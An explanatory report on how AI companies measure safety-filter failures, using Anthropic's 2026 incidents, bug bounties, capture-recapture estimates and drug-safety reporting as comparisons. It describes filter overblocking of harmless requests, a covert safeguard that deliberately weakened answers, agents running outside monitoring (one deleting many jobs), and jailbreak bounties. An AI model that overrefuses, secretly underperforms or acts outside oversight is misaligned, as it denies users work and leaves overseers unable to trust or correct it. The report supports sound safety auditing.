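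Outsiders sometimes learn of a failure before the company does. Anthropic pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for working attacks on its filters and for stolen access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a tip that Anthropic received in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biology filter to block its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But a company receives tips only from people who notice a failure and want to report it, and someone selling a working attack has good reason not to.

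Investigators can also start from known harm and trace it back to the use of an AI model. In July 2026 Microsoft described a campaign that stole data from hotel guests over hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic has linked the same method to a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude. Usually, though, a victim can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

A company may lack records of a harm even when the damage is obvious. According to ai.rud.is, AI agents at Anthropic that were working outside its monitoring were discovered only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

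### The biology cases of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of a search for biological misuse. It had gone through 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It considered most of them "ordinary civilian science", though some had notable dual-use potential. The company also described five cases in detail:

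| Research | Claude models named | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity better | None | Blocked a grant application, which prompted the investigation |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models, but weaker ones helped for weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Let through a grant application focused on weakening the virus |
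| Venom peptides for painkillers and other drugs | None | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigned toxins | None | Mostly did not intervene |

Few of the warning signs were in the exchanges themselves. In the orthopoxvirus case, investigators traced logins to internet addresses also used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The bird flu researcher used a randomly generated username and connected through rented American servers.

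Under Anthropic's policy, none of the five cases is clearly a filter error. The filter stopped the first application. The bird flu work ran on models with lighter safeguards, and Anthropic considered those models too weak to help much. Anthropic says the filter worked as designed in the last two cases, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The case closest to a miss came after the first investigation. The platform's operator returned within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit research on chikungunya that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

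In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. An auditor who agreed with him could count several of these cases as misses.

The figure of 35 is not a false negative rate on either view, because it includes a lot of harmless research and Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 35 its filter had flagged. The search covered only activity the company could connect to certain institutions, so it would not have found a lone attacker. Research efforts also vary widely in size. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, while the orthopoxvirus application took about an hour.

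A company could use a similar search to calculate an error rate if reviewers labelled the exchanges without knowing what the filter had decided. If they found 200 harmful exchanges and the filter had flagged 150 of them, it would have missed 25%. That rate would apply only to the kinds of users and harm that the search could find.

### What a bug bounty measures

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report ways of defeating its filter. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal techniques, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. In an earlier public contest, 339 participants got past the filter on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50, so for the average amount of work the top bounty would come to $520 an hour.

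These figures measure the effort needed to defeat a filter, not how often it fails in ordinary traffic. A filter that takes 50 hours to defeat could have a very low false negative rate if hardly anyone tries for that long, or a high one if someone publishes a working technique and thousands copy it. The number of successful reports is only a lower bound on the number of weaknesses, because some people who find one will keep it secret or sell it. A bounty for universal techniques also gives nobody a reason to report a technique that works on only one question.

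The effort needed to get past a filter can also fall quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biology filter. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. These are elapsed times, so they don't measure how many hours of human work the attacker replaced, but they do show that an automated attacker may get past a filter in a day or two even if people need weeks.

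Bounties can help measure how well offline monitoring works. Anthropic planned to run its monitors on traffic from bounty participants, who it knows are trying to get past the filter. It can then count how many of the successful attempts the monitors detect. The monitors may detect a smaller share of real attacks, because real attackers have more reason to hide what they are doing.

### Eleven months without a filter

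Bounty hunters attack a filter that is running, so they would not have found the failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many of these firms couldn't have screened out even people seeking to make known chemical or biological weapons.

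The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. A simple count of flags by platform could have exposed the problem. Even at a trigger rate of 0.05%, the figure from Anthropic's shadow deployment, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags. A total of zero was not plausible, especially since some of the contractors' job was to ask for harmful content.

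Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

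Because the model read every transcript, an empty result is much stronger evidence against widespread misuse than one from a random sample of a few thousand exchanges would be. Its strength depends on the model's recall. If recall is 50%, there are probably no more than 4 harmful transcripts, but if it is 10%, there could still be 28.

The model read what people typed, so it could also have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. According to ai.rud.is, the review covered retained transcripts, which excludes any that Anthropic no longer had. It also flagged transcripts one at a time, so it could have missed a project that a contractor spread over many of them.

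The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. Even if the 30 transcripts that were read contain no misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could. Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, which would have given them a good excuse for asking dangerous questions. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have taken little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

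Anthropic also found it reassuring that most of the conversations were short, because it thinks a novice would need help over weeks or months to build a weapon. But in 2025 it acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. thezvi similarly argues that a person stuck on only one or two steps could get a lot out of a single conversation.

### Coverage and accuracy

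A filter's false negative rate applies only to the traffic it checks. If coverage is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter actually checks, then

Share of harm caught = coverage × (1 − FNR).

The hypothetical filter catches 80% of the harmful exchanges it checks. If 10% of harmful exchanges went through a platform where somebody had switched it off, it would catch only 72% overall. Retraining the filter would not help it catch those exchanges, and an audit that sampled the filter's logs would never include them. thezvi suspects that many people who claim to have got around a filter used a route it didn't cover and didn't need a clever attack.

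Companies can measure a filter's coverage with two fairly simple tests. The first is to compare the number of exchanges the model answered on each platform with the number the filter checked. The second, which the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends, is to regularly send requests that the filter ought to block. If the model answers one, something is wrong with the filter on that platform. The post also recommends separate switches for blocking and logging, so that turning off one leaves a record in the other.

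Neither test covers a platform that nobody thought to include. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026, while the biology filters were still off. It later admitted that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and it has since raised its February risk rating from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

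Anthropic had the same problem when it searched its records of cybersecurity exercises for the break-ins mentioned above. The models ran without cybersecurity filters, so these were not filter misses. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the company began the search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.

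The company had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because it was not in them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test, because a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the search also already knew what those four incidents looked like.

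### Estimating what nobody found

A company can run two searches on the same traffic and use the overlap between their results to estimate how many harms both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked.

Suppose offline monitoring finds 40 accounts that misused a model last month. A separate investigation finds 35, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The investigation therefore found half of the monitor's 40 accounts. If it also found half of all the accounts involved in misuse, its 35 are half of the total, which must be 70:

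Estimated total = 40 × 35 / 20 = 70

The two lists contain 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different accounts, so an estimated 15 are on neither list. Because the numbers are small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 56 to 83 accounts, or 1 to 28 unseen.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so that the investigation is no more likely to find an account that the monitor found than one it missed. The odds ratio measures how far this is from true. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of the investigation finding an account are twice as high if the monitor found it too. The number of unseen accounts is then

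Unseen = odds ratio × (found only by the monitor × found only by the investigation) / found by both

In the example, this is the odds ratio times 20 × 15 / 20, or 15 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Unseen accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 8 | about 63 |
| 1 (independent) | 15 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 85 |
| 4 | 60 | 115 |

The company would see the same 40, 35 and 20 in every row, so it can't tell from these counts which row is right.

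Ratios above 1 seem more likely in practice. Both searches will find careless attackers more easily than careful ones, and both may use similar language models. Investigators also often start from accounts that the monitor has flagged, which adds to the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the worst case, some accounts are invisible to both searches. If there were 100 of these in addition to the 70, the formula would still give an estimate of 70.

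The estimate can also be too high. If the company bans every account as soon as the monitor finds it, investigators who search only active accounts will miss those accounts, and the overlap will shrink. To avoid both problems, the two teams should search the same period separately and compare their lists before anyone shares leads. They also need to count the same thing, since a list of accounts can't be matched with a list of exchanges until someone works out which account each exchange came from.

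Anthropic's two transcript searches would fail this test. The formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 incidents in total, so none unseen, but Anthropic designed the second search after finding all four, which means the searches weren't independent. A third, separate source, such as outside tips, can reveal some of the dependence between the first two, but not the harms that all three miss.

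## What do user complaints show, and what has drug safety learned from such reports?

Users report some of a filter's errors through feedback buttons, public bug reports and screenshots. Within hours of a launch, these reports can reveal a kind of wrong block that no test had covered. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often a filter errs, and almost nobody complains when it lets through something it should have blocked. Drug regulators, who have collected similar reports since the 1960s, use them to spot new dangers and use other sources to estimate how common those dangers are.

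### From errors to complaints

A user who is wrongly blocked has to notice the block and then take the trouble to report it:

Complaints = errors × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The invented service wrongly flags 8,000 harmless exchanges. The number of complaints it receives depends heavily on the other two terms:

| Situation | Wrong flags | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting | Complaints |
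|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small notice on the screen | 8,000 | 25% | 1% | 20 |
| Prominent notice | 8,000 | 100% | 1% | 80 |
| Prominent notice and press coverage | 8,000 | 100% | 5% | 400 |
| The same, after engineers halve the errors | 4,000 | 100% | 5% | 200 |

From the first row to the last, complaints rise tenfold while errors fall by half. Some complaints also involve no filter error. Attackers can complain about requests the filter rightly blocked, and users often can't tell a filter's block from a refusal by the main model.

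The invented filter also misses 500 harmful exchanges, but the users got what they wanted, so they have no reason to complain. If the misses doubled to 1,000, the number of complaints would stay the same. Victims are unlikely to report the misses either, because someone who receives a fraudulent email rarely knows that an AI model wrote it. Users may complain about content they didn't want, such as a gory picture in answer to an innocent request. For help with weapons or hacking, though, complaints are close to useless as a measure of misses. A company that judged its filter by complaints alone would be tempted to keep loosening it, since each step would bring fewer complaints and the extra misses would go unnoticed.

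Complaints are much better than random audits at revealing new kinds of wrong block. Suppose a fault affects one account in 100,000 but blocks every session on that account. A random audit would rarely sample one of those sessions, but the account's owner would notice on the first day.

### The Fable 5 and Gemini complaints

Something very similar happened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes a public bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In the coding tool Claude Code, the filter switched him to a weaker model at the start of "essentially every session", including one where he had typed only "hello!".

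According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, Famulare also saw the block in six sessions in a row and concluded that the filter was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request. That text included the names of his connected data sources, such as "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections". Engineers could check this explanation in minutes by sending "hello!" with and without the names. A benchmark of typical user prompts would never have included those names.

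Users' explanations are less reliable than their observations. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch for *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a downgrade, and that the filter seemed to look for keywords. Anthropic later described a two-stage cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 that does more than match keywords. Reviewers can still use his complaint by sampling requests for secure code.

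Many of the blocks that people complained about were deliberate. An immunologist protested that the word "cancer" set off the filter, and Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) showed the same thing with basic questions about the disease. Anthropic told the outlet that it had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most biology queries. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), which reports that several users reproduced the block on a greeting, adds a botanist and a developer who was checking his own code. Sorted by likely cause, the complaints look like this:

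| What the user was doing | Likely reason for the block | Error under the launch policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "hello!" in a coding tool | Disease-related names sent with every request | Yes |
| Asking basic questions about cancer | Anthropic was blocking almost all biology | No |
| Calculating photosynthesis | Anthropic was blocking almost all biology | No |
| Editing the CV of a security architect | Words about cybersecurity | Probably |
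| Asking for secure code | Words about cybersecurity, or the safety margin | Unclear |
| Checking one's own code for security flaws | The safety margin | Probably not |

All six are false positives on the user-based count, if the users were honest about what they were doing. Retraining the filter would fix the first, but the second and third needed a change of policy, which Anthropic made in August.

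The volume of complaints didn't show that errors were common. Claburn estimates that Claude has 18 to 30 million users and says that even a small percentage of them "makes a racket". If the filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of 18 million people and 1% of those complained in public, there would be 180 complaints, which is easily enough to attract bad press.

Complaints can also go out of date quickly. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, the question triggered a downgrade. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Either Anthropic had changed the filter or the filter's results can vary for the same question. A complaint that records the time, the product and the filter version is far more useful to an investigator than a screenshot.

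When the model returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier, the complaints shifted to programming. According to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, users reported blocks when their files or prompts contained "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". The last two are common in code. In the programming language Rust, for example, "unsafe" is a keyword that marks sections where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. Anthropic had already warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, so the complaints confirmed the direction of the change. A test based on these complaints could measure part of the change by running the filter on a few hundred harmless files that contain one of these words, then again with the word replaced.

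Comparing complaint counts from June and July would be a mistake, because users' chance of noticing a block had probably changed. Famulare described the switch in Claude Code as silent, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer. By July, Claude Code showed the switch openly.

The evidence about Google's Gemini app is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on a small campaign site, claims that an update in late August made the app refuse harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. It cites a fall in the app's rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, but a star rating reflects everything people dislike about an app. Its main evidence is one user's series of 26 tests, for which it gives two dates: August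 9, which is before the update, and September 9, which is after the article was published. Some users were clearly annoyed, but the article doesn't establish that Google's filter had become less accurate.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, the safeguard that limits Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models was meant to go unnoticed. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations or making small changes to its weights.

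The critics Goldman quotes had learned of the safeguard from the system card. They objected to the policy, and none described a particular answer it had weakened. Because users had almost no chance of noticing the safeguard, complaints contained no information about how often it affected the wrong people. The disclosure may even have produced false reports, since anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning now had a reason to suspect sabotage.

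Anthropic backed down on June 10, a day after launch. It told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026). Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, quotes a fuller explanation from the company's developer account. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives".

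That argument makes sense as engineering, because an attacker who can't tell when a safeguard has acted can't easily learn to avoid it. But Anthropic gave no figure for "very few", and the users best placed to contradict it couldn't know they were affected. A company that hides an intervention can't rely on complaints to check its own estimate, so it has a greater need for a sampling audit.

Since the change, flagged requests have gone to a weaker model, and users can see when this happens. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Complaints could therefore rise both because the safeguard became visible and because it made more mistakes, and a count of complaints can't separate the two causes.

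### How drug safety reporting works

Regulators approve a drug after trials that usually involve a few thousand people. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that the trial will produce no cases. If a million people then take it, about 100 will suffer liver failure. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, and many end before slow harms appear. Benchmarks for safety filters have the same weaknesses, because they are too small to reveal rare errors and don't represent the product's future users well.

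The thalidomide disaster around 1960, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, led governments to keep monitoring drugs after approval. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first to set up reporting systems, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization started an international programme.

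These systems rely on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. They don't have to prove it. In the United States they can choose whether to report, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The reports end up in large databases:

- **FAERS** belongs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- **EudraVigilance** belongs to the European Medicines Agency.
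- **VigiBase** is the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs and national agencies supply.

Analysts search the databases for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new or unexpectedly frequent reaction and give a reason to investigate. The consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA to put its strongest warning on all statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, because of a severe form of muscle breakdown. Pink Sheet's *AERS Database Cannot Determine Adverse Event Incidence, FDA Says* reports that the agency refused and said its database couldn't show how often the reaction occurred.

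### How much goes unreported

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to regulators. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched systematically for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median estimate was that 94% were unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

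Under-reporting varies too much for a regulator to reliably estimate the number of reactions by multiplying reports by a fixed factor. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. At 82% it stands for between five and six, and at 98% for 50, so 100 reports could mean anything from about 560 reactions to 5,000. Later estimates vary even more. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared FAERS reports with the number of reactions expected given how widely each drug was used. For statins, the database held between roughly 0.01% and 44% of the expected number, depending on the reaction.

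Even serious reactions often go unreported. Across studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85% of cases went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. In one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

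*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) links under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and beliefs, such as the belief that only serious reactions are worth reporting. Users of an AI model have even less reason to report a wrong block. It usually delays them by only a minute, and rephrasing the question or asking a rival model is quicker than filing a bug report.

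Researchers can estimate the reporting rate for a particular drug with a second source of data. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) counted the spontaneous reports for two kinds of eye drops per 10,000 standard daily doses sold. They compared this rate with the number of reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients.

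An AI company can do the same with a sampling audit of its flags. In the invented service, an audit finds 8,000 wrong flags, and suppose the company received 80 complaints about them:

| Subject | Wrong flags (from the audit) | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Programming | 6,000 | 20 | about 3 |

The audit shows three times as many errors in programming as in biology, yet users complain more about biology. Billing can cause differences like this. According to Anthropic's help page, users pay for biology requests that the filter blocks before any answer appears, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, which gives biology users one more reason to complain.

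### How publicity changes the number of reports

Publicity can greatly distort a count of reports, as it did for cerivastatin, a statin that its manufacturer withdrew in 2001. An estimated 15% of muscle breakdown cases reached the FDA before doctors received a letter warning them about the condition, and 35% did afterwards. The number of reports would therefore have more than doubled even if the drug had harmed the same number of people.

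Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between drugs. Over the whole period, the FDA received reports of an estimated 31% of cerivastatin cases but only 5% of cases with atorvastatin, a rival drug. If both had caused the same number of cases, cerivastatin would have had about six times as many reports. Comparing complaints about Fable 5, whose filter was in the news for weeks, with complaints about a less prominent model could mislead in the same way.

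When a software company asks for complaints, the number it receives can rise within hours. On July 8, 2026, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, asked people on X what the app still did badly. According to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026), he had more than 1,400 replies within 12 hours and over 1,700 by the next morning. People replied because Woodward had made complaining easy and given them reason to think someone would read their replies, not because the app had suddenly become worse.

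*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several such effects by name, and most have an obvious counterpart in filter complaints:

- **Notoriety effect:** reports of a reaction increase once people have heard of it. After the "hello" story, more users would have tried typing "hello".
- **Spillover effect:** attention to one drug increases reports about similar drugs. Users of other AI models may start reporting blocks they used to ignore.
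- **Weber effect:** reports rise just after a drug reaches the market and then decline.

The Weber effect is the easiest to misread. If complaints fall by half in the second month, a company may credit its engineers when users have actually learned which subjects to avoid or cancelled their subscriptions.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug analysts can't calculate a rate from reports alone, but they can ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares that share with the share among reports about all other drugs. For filters, it could compare complaints about one version with complaints about the others. Here is an invented case:

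| | About blood tests | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Other versions | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

PRR = (60 / 300) / (40 / 1,000) = 20% / 4% = 5

Analysts commonly treat a combination as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if the version made no difference. Here, the expected number of the new version's complaints that concern blood tests is about 23, but there are 60. The statistic is about 83, far above the threshold, and the 95% interval for the PRR is about 3.4 to 7.3.

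The reporting odds ratio is a closely related measure that divides the odds instead of the shares, which gives (60 / 240) / (40 / 960) = 6. *Disproportionality Analysis of Oral Toxicities Associated with PI3K/AKT/mTOR Pathway Inhibitors* calls it generally the more robust of the two for FAERS data and stresses that such ratios describe patterns of reporting, not a patient's risk.

The company should look into blood tests. But it can't conclude that the new version wrongly blocks five times as many questions about them, or even that it blocks more. Suppose the new version at first drew 1,500 complaints, including the same 60 about blood tests. That was 4% of the total, so the PRR was 1. Engineers then fixed a fault in how the filter handled programming, and 1,200 complaints disappeared. The remaining 300 still included the 60 about blood tests, so the PRR rose to 5, although the filter treated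 blood tests exactly as before.

The same arithmetic in reverse can hide a real problem. If a new programming fault brought in 1,200 extra complaints, a PRR of 5 for blood tests would fall to 1. Drug analysts call this masking. If an update made every kind of wrong block ten times as common, and users complained at the same rate, the mix of complaints would stay the same, so no ratio would change. The PRR can therefore help to find a fault in one subject, but it won't detect that a filter has become stricter on every subject, which a simple count of flags would.

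Poor records add further uncertainty. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* found 31 types of reaction with a signal for taking the two drugs together. Only 21 still had a signal when the analysis used only complete reports, which were just over half of the total. Part of that drop reflects the smaller sample. Duplicate reports can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 60 complaints about blood tests all came from staff at one clinic describing the same afternoon, the company would have evidence of a single incident, and the interval above would be far too narrow.

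### Checking a signal against known use

To find out whether a signal reflects a real risk, regulators need to know how many people took the drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues followed about 250,000 patients in American health plans. They found 5.34 hospital cases of severe muscle breakdown for every 10,000 patients treated with cerivastatin for a year, against 0.44 for three other statins. Publicity can't explain this twelvefold difference, because the researchers looked for cases in medical records instead of waiting for reports.

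The FDA now routinely conducts active surveillance, in which investigators look for harm among a known number of exposed people. It does this through Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems. Each partner keeps its own patient data, runs the FDA's query on them and sends back summary results.

An early version of Sentinel examined dabigatran, a blood thinner that reached the US market in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The FDA had received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran. But doctors had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding, and were probably less inclined to report bleeding in patients taking it. In 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding in the gut or skull was 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

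In 2014 the FDA published a larger study of more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Those on dabigatran had less bleeding in the skull and fewer strokes, but about 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The original reports were therefore badly misleading about bleeding in general, but right about gut bleeding in older patients.

An AI company already has the equivalent of Sentinel's data in its logs. It could check the blood-test signal by finding all questions about blood tests in the traffic and having reviewers judge a sample of those that the filter flagged. Two different results would fit the same complaints:

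| | Harmless blood-test questions | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other versions | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 40 |
| New version, if the signal is real | 50,000 | 1,500 | 3% | 60 |
| New version, if the signal is false | 300,000 | 1,500 | 0.5% | 60 |

In the last row, the new version is no worse than the others. People ask it about blood tests more often, perhaps because a health app uses it. In every row, 4% of wrongly blocked users complain, so complaints alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

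Drug companies must also report at fixed intervals, even if no one has reported a problem. The European Union normally requires a safety report on a new drug every six months for two years, then yearly for two years, then every three years. The manufacturer estimates how many patients took the drug, lists new signals and what it did about them, and reassesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. A report on a filter could follow the same plan, giving the number of exchanges checked instead of the number of patients treated. But six months would be too long between reports for a filter that changes as often as Fable 5's.

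### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug keeps the same composition for decades, so reports from different years concern the same product. Companies change filters without notice, so a hundred complaints from one summer may describe several filters that no longer exist. Filters also face attackers who study them and adapt, while patients' bodies don't learn to defeat a drug's safety measures. Attackers could also flood the complaint system with protests about a block they want removed, and they would easily succeed if the company loosened its filter whenever complaints piled up.

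The most important difference between drug reports and filter complaints is who suffers the harm. A patient who has a bad reaction feels it, and a doctor often sees it, so either can report it. When a filter misses a request for help with a cyberattack, the user benefits and someone else is harmed. Sentinel works because injured patients appear in hospital records, but no comparable records link a stolen database to the AI answer that helped the thief. Drug safety methods therefore transfer fairly well to wrong blocks but poorly to misses, which a company has to find through its own audits and searches.

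In some respects filters are easier to study than drugs. Doctors who suspect a drug sometimes stop it to see whether the symptoms go away, and occasionally give it again to see whether they return. The second step, called a rechallenge, can be dangerous. An engineer can safely rerun a blocked request a thousand times, removing one word at a time to find out what set off the filter. The company also knows exactly how many requests the filter checked, and it has the original exchange, at least until it deletes the record. Outsiders have neither the count nor the exchanges, so they rely on public bug reports and social media posts. They are worse off than an analyst using the FDA's FAERS database, because no public database collects filter errors across companies in a standard form.

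Some researchers want a reporting system for AI that is closer to the one in medicine. Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho of Stanford University argued in a 2025 policy brief, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, that governments should gather reports of harm from AI systems already in use, to learn about risks that tests before launch don't reveal. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A blocked question about blood tests would never qualify, and a miss would qualify only if somebody traced serious damage back to the model.

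Each report in a database of filter errors should describe what went wrong and give the date, the product, the filter version if the user can see it, and the notice that appeared on the screen. Companies would have to add how many exchanges each version had checked on each subject. Without those counts, the filter with the most users would probably rank worst even if it made the fewest mistakes per exchange.

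## What do appeals and reversed decisions show?

Unlike a complaint, an appeal requires the company to review its decision and either confirm or reverse it. Companies and regulators often publish the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Readers easily mistake this for the error rate, the share of all decisions that were wrong, but the overturn rate can be many times higher or lower.

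### What users can appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a social platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user how to contest the decision. The user can complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision. The user can also go to court, or to an independent dispute body whose costs the platform pays. Dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

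People can also appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so platform appeals reveal some misses as well as wrong removals. But an AI filter's misses rarely lead to appeals, for the same reason they rarely lead to complaints.

AI companies mostly limit appeals to decisions about accounts. A user banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out a form asking its safeguards team to investigate. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) tells users to appeal by email or through its support team, and says the company may consider new information they provide.

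Individual blocked requests are rarely reviewed. When Fable's filter blocks a request, Anthropic lets the user edit the message, accept a weaker model's answer or send feedback. Security professionals in the company's verification program can also request a review. In an email to one member, Anthropic (2026) offered a "false positive escalation form" and promised that its team would review the specific block.

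AI companies' appeal figures cover bans, and people can lose an account for reasons unrelated to a filter, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions against users. Users appeal 50,000 of them, and the platform reverses 2,000. The overturn rate is 4%, and the reversals are 0.2% of all decisions. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has rechecked the 950,000 decisions that users didn't appeal. Even if the platform decided every appeal correctly, the total number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 2,000 to 952,000.

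Reviewers then recheck a random 1,000 of the 950,000 unappealed decisions and find 30 wrong. That 3% error rate suggests that about 28,500 of the unappealed decisions are wrong. Adding the 2,000 reversals gives 30,500 wrong decisions, about 3% of the total, with a margin of error of roughly 10,000. Appeals had uncovered about one in 15 of these errors.

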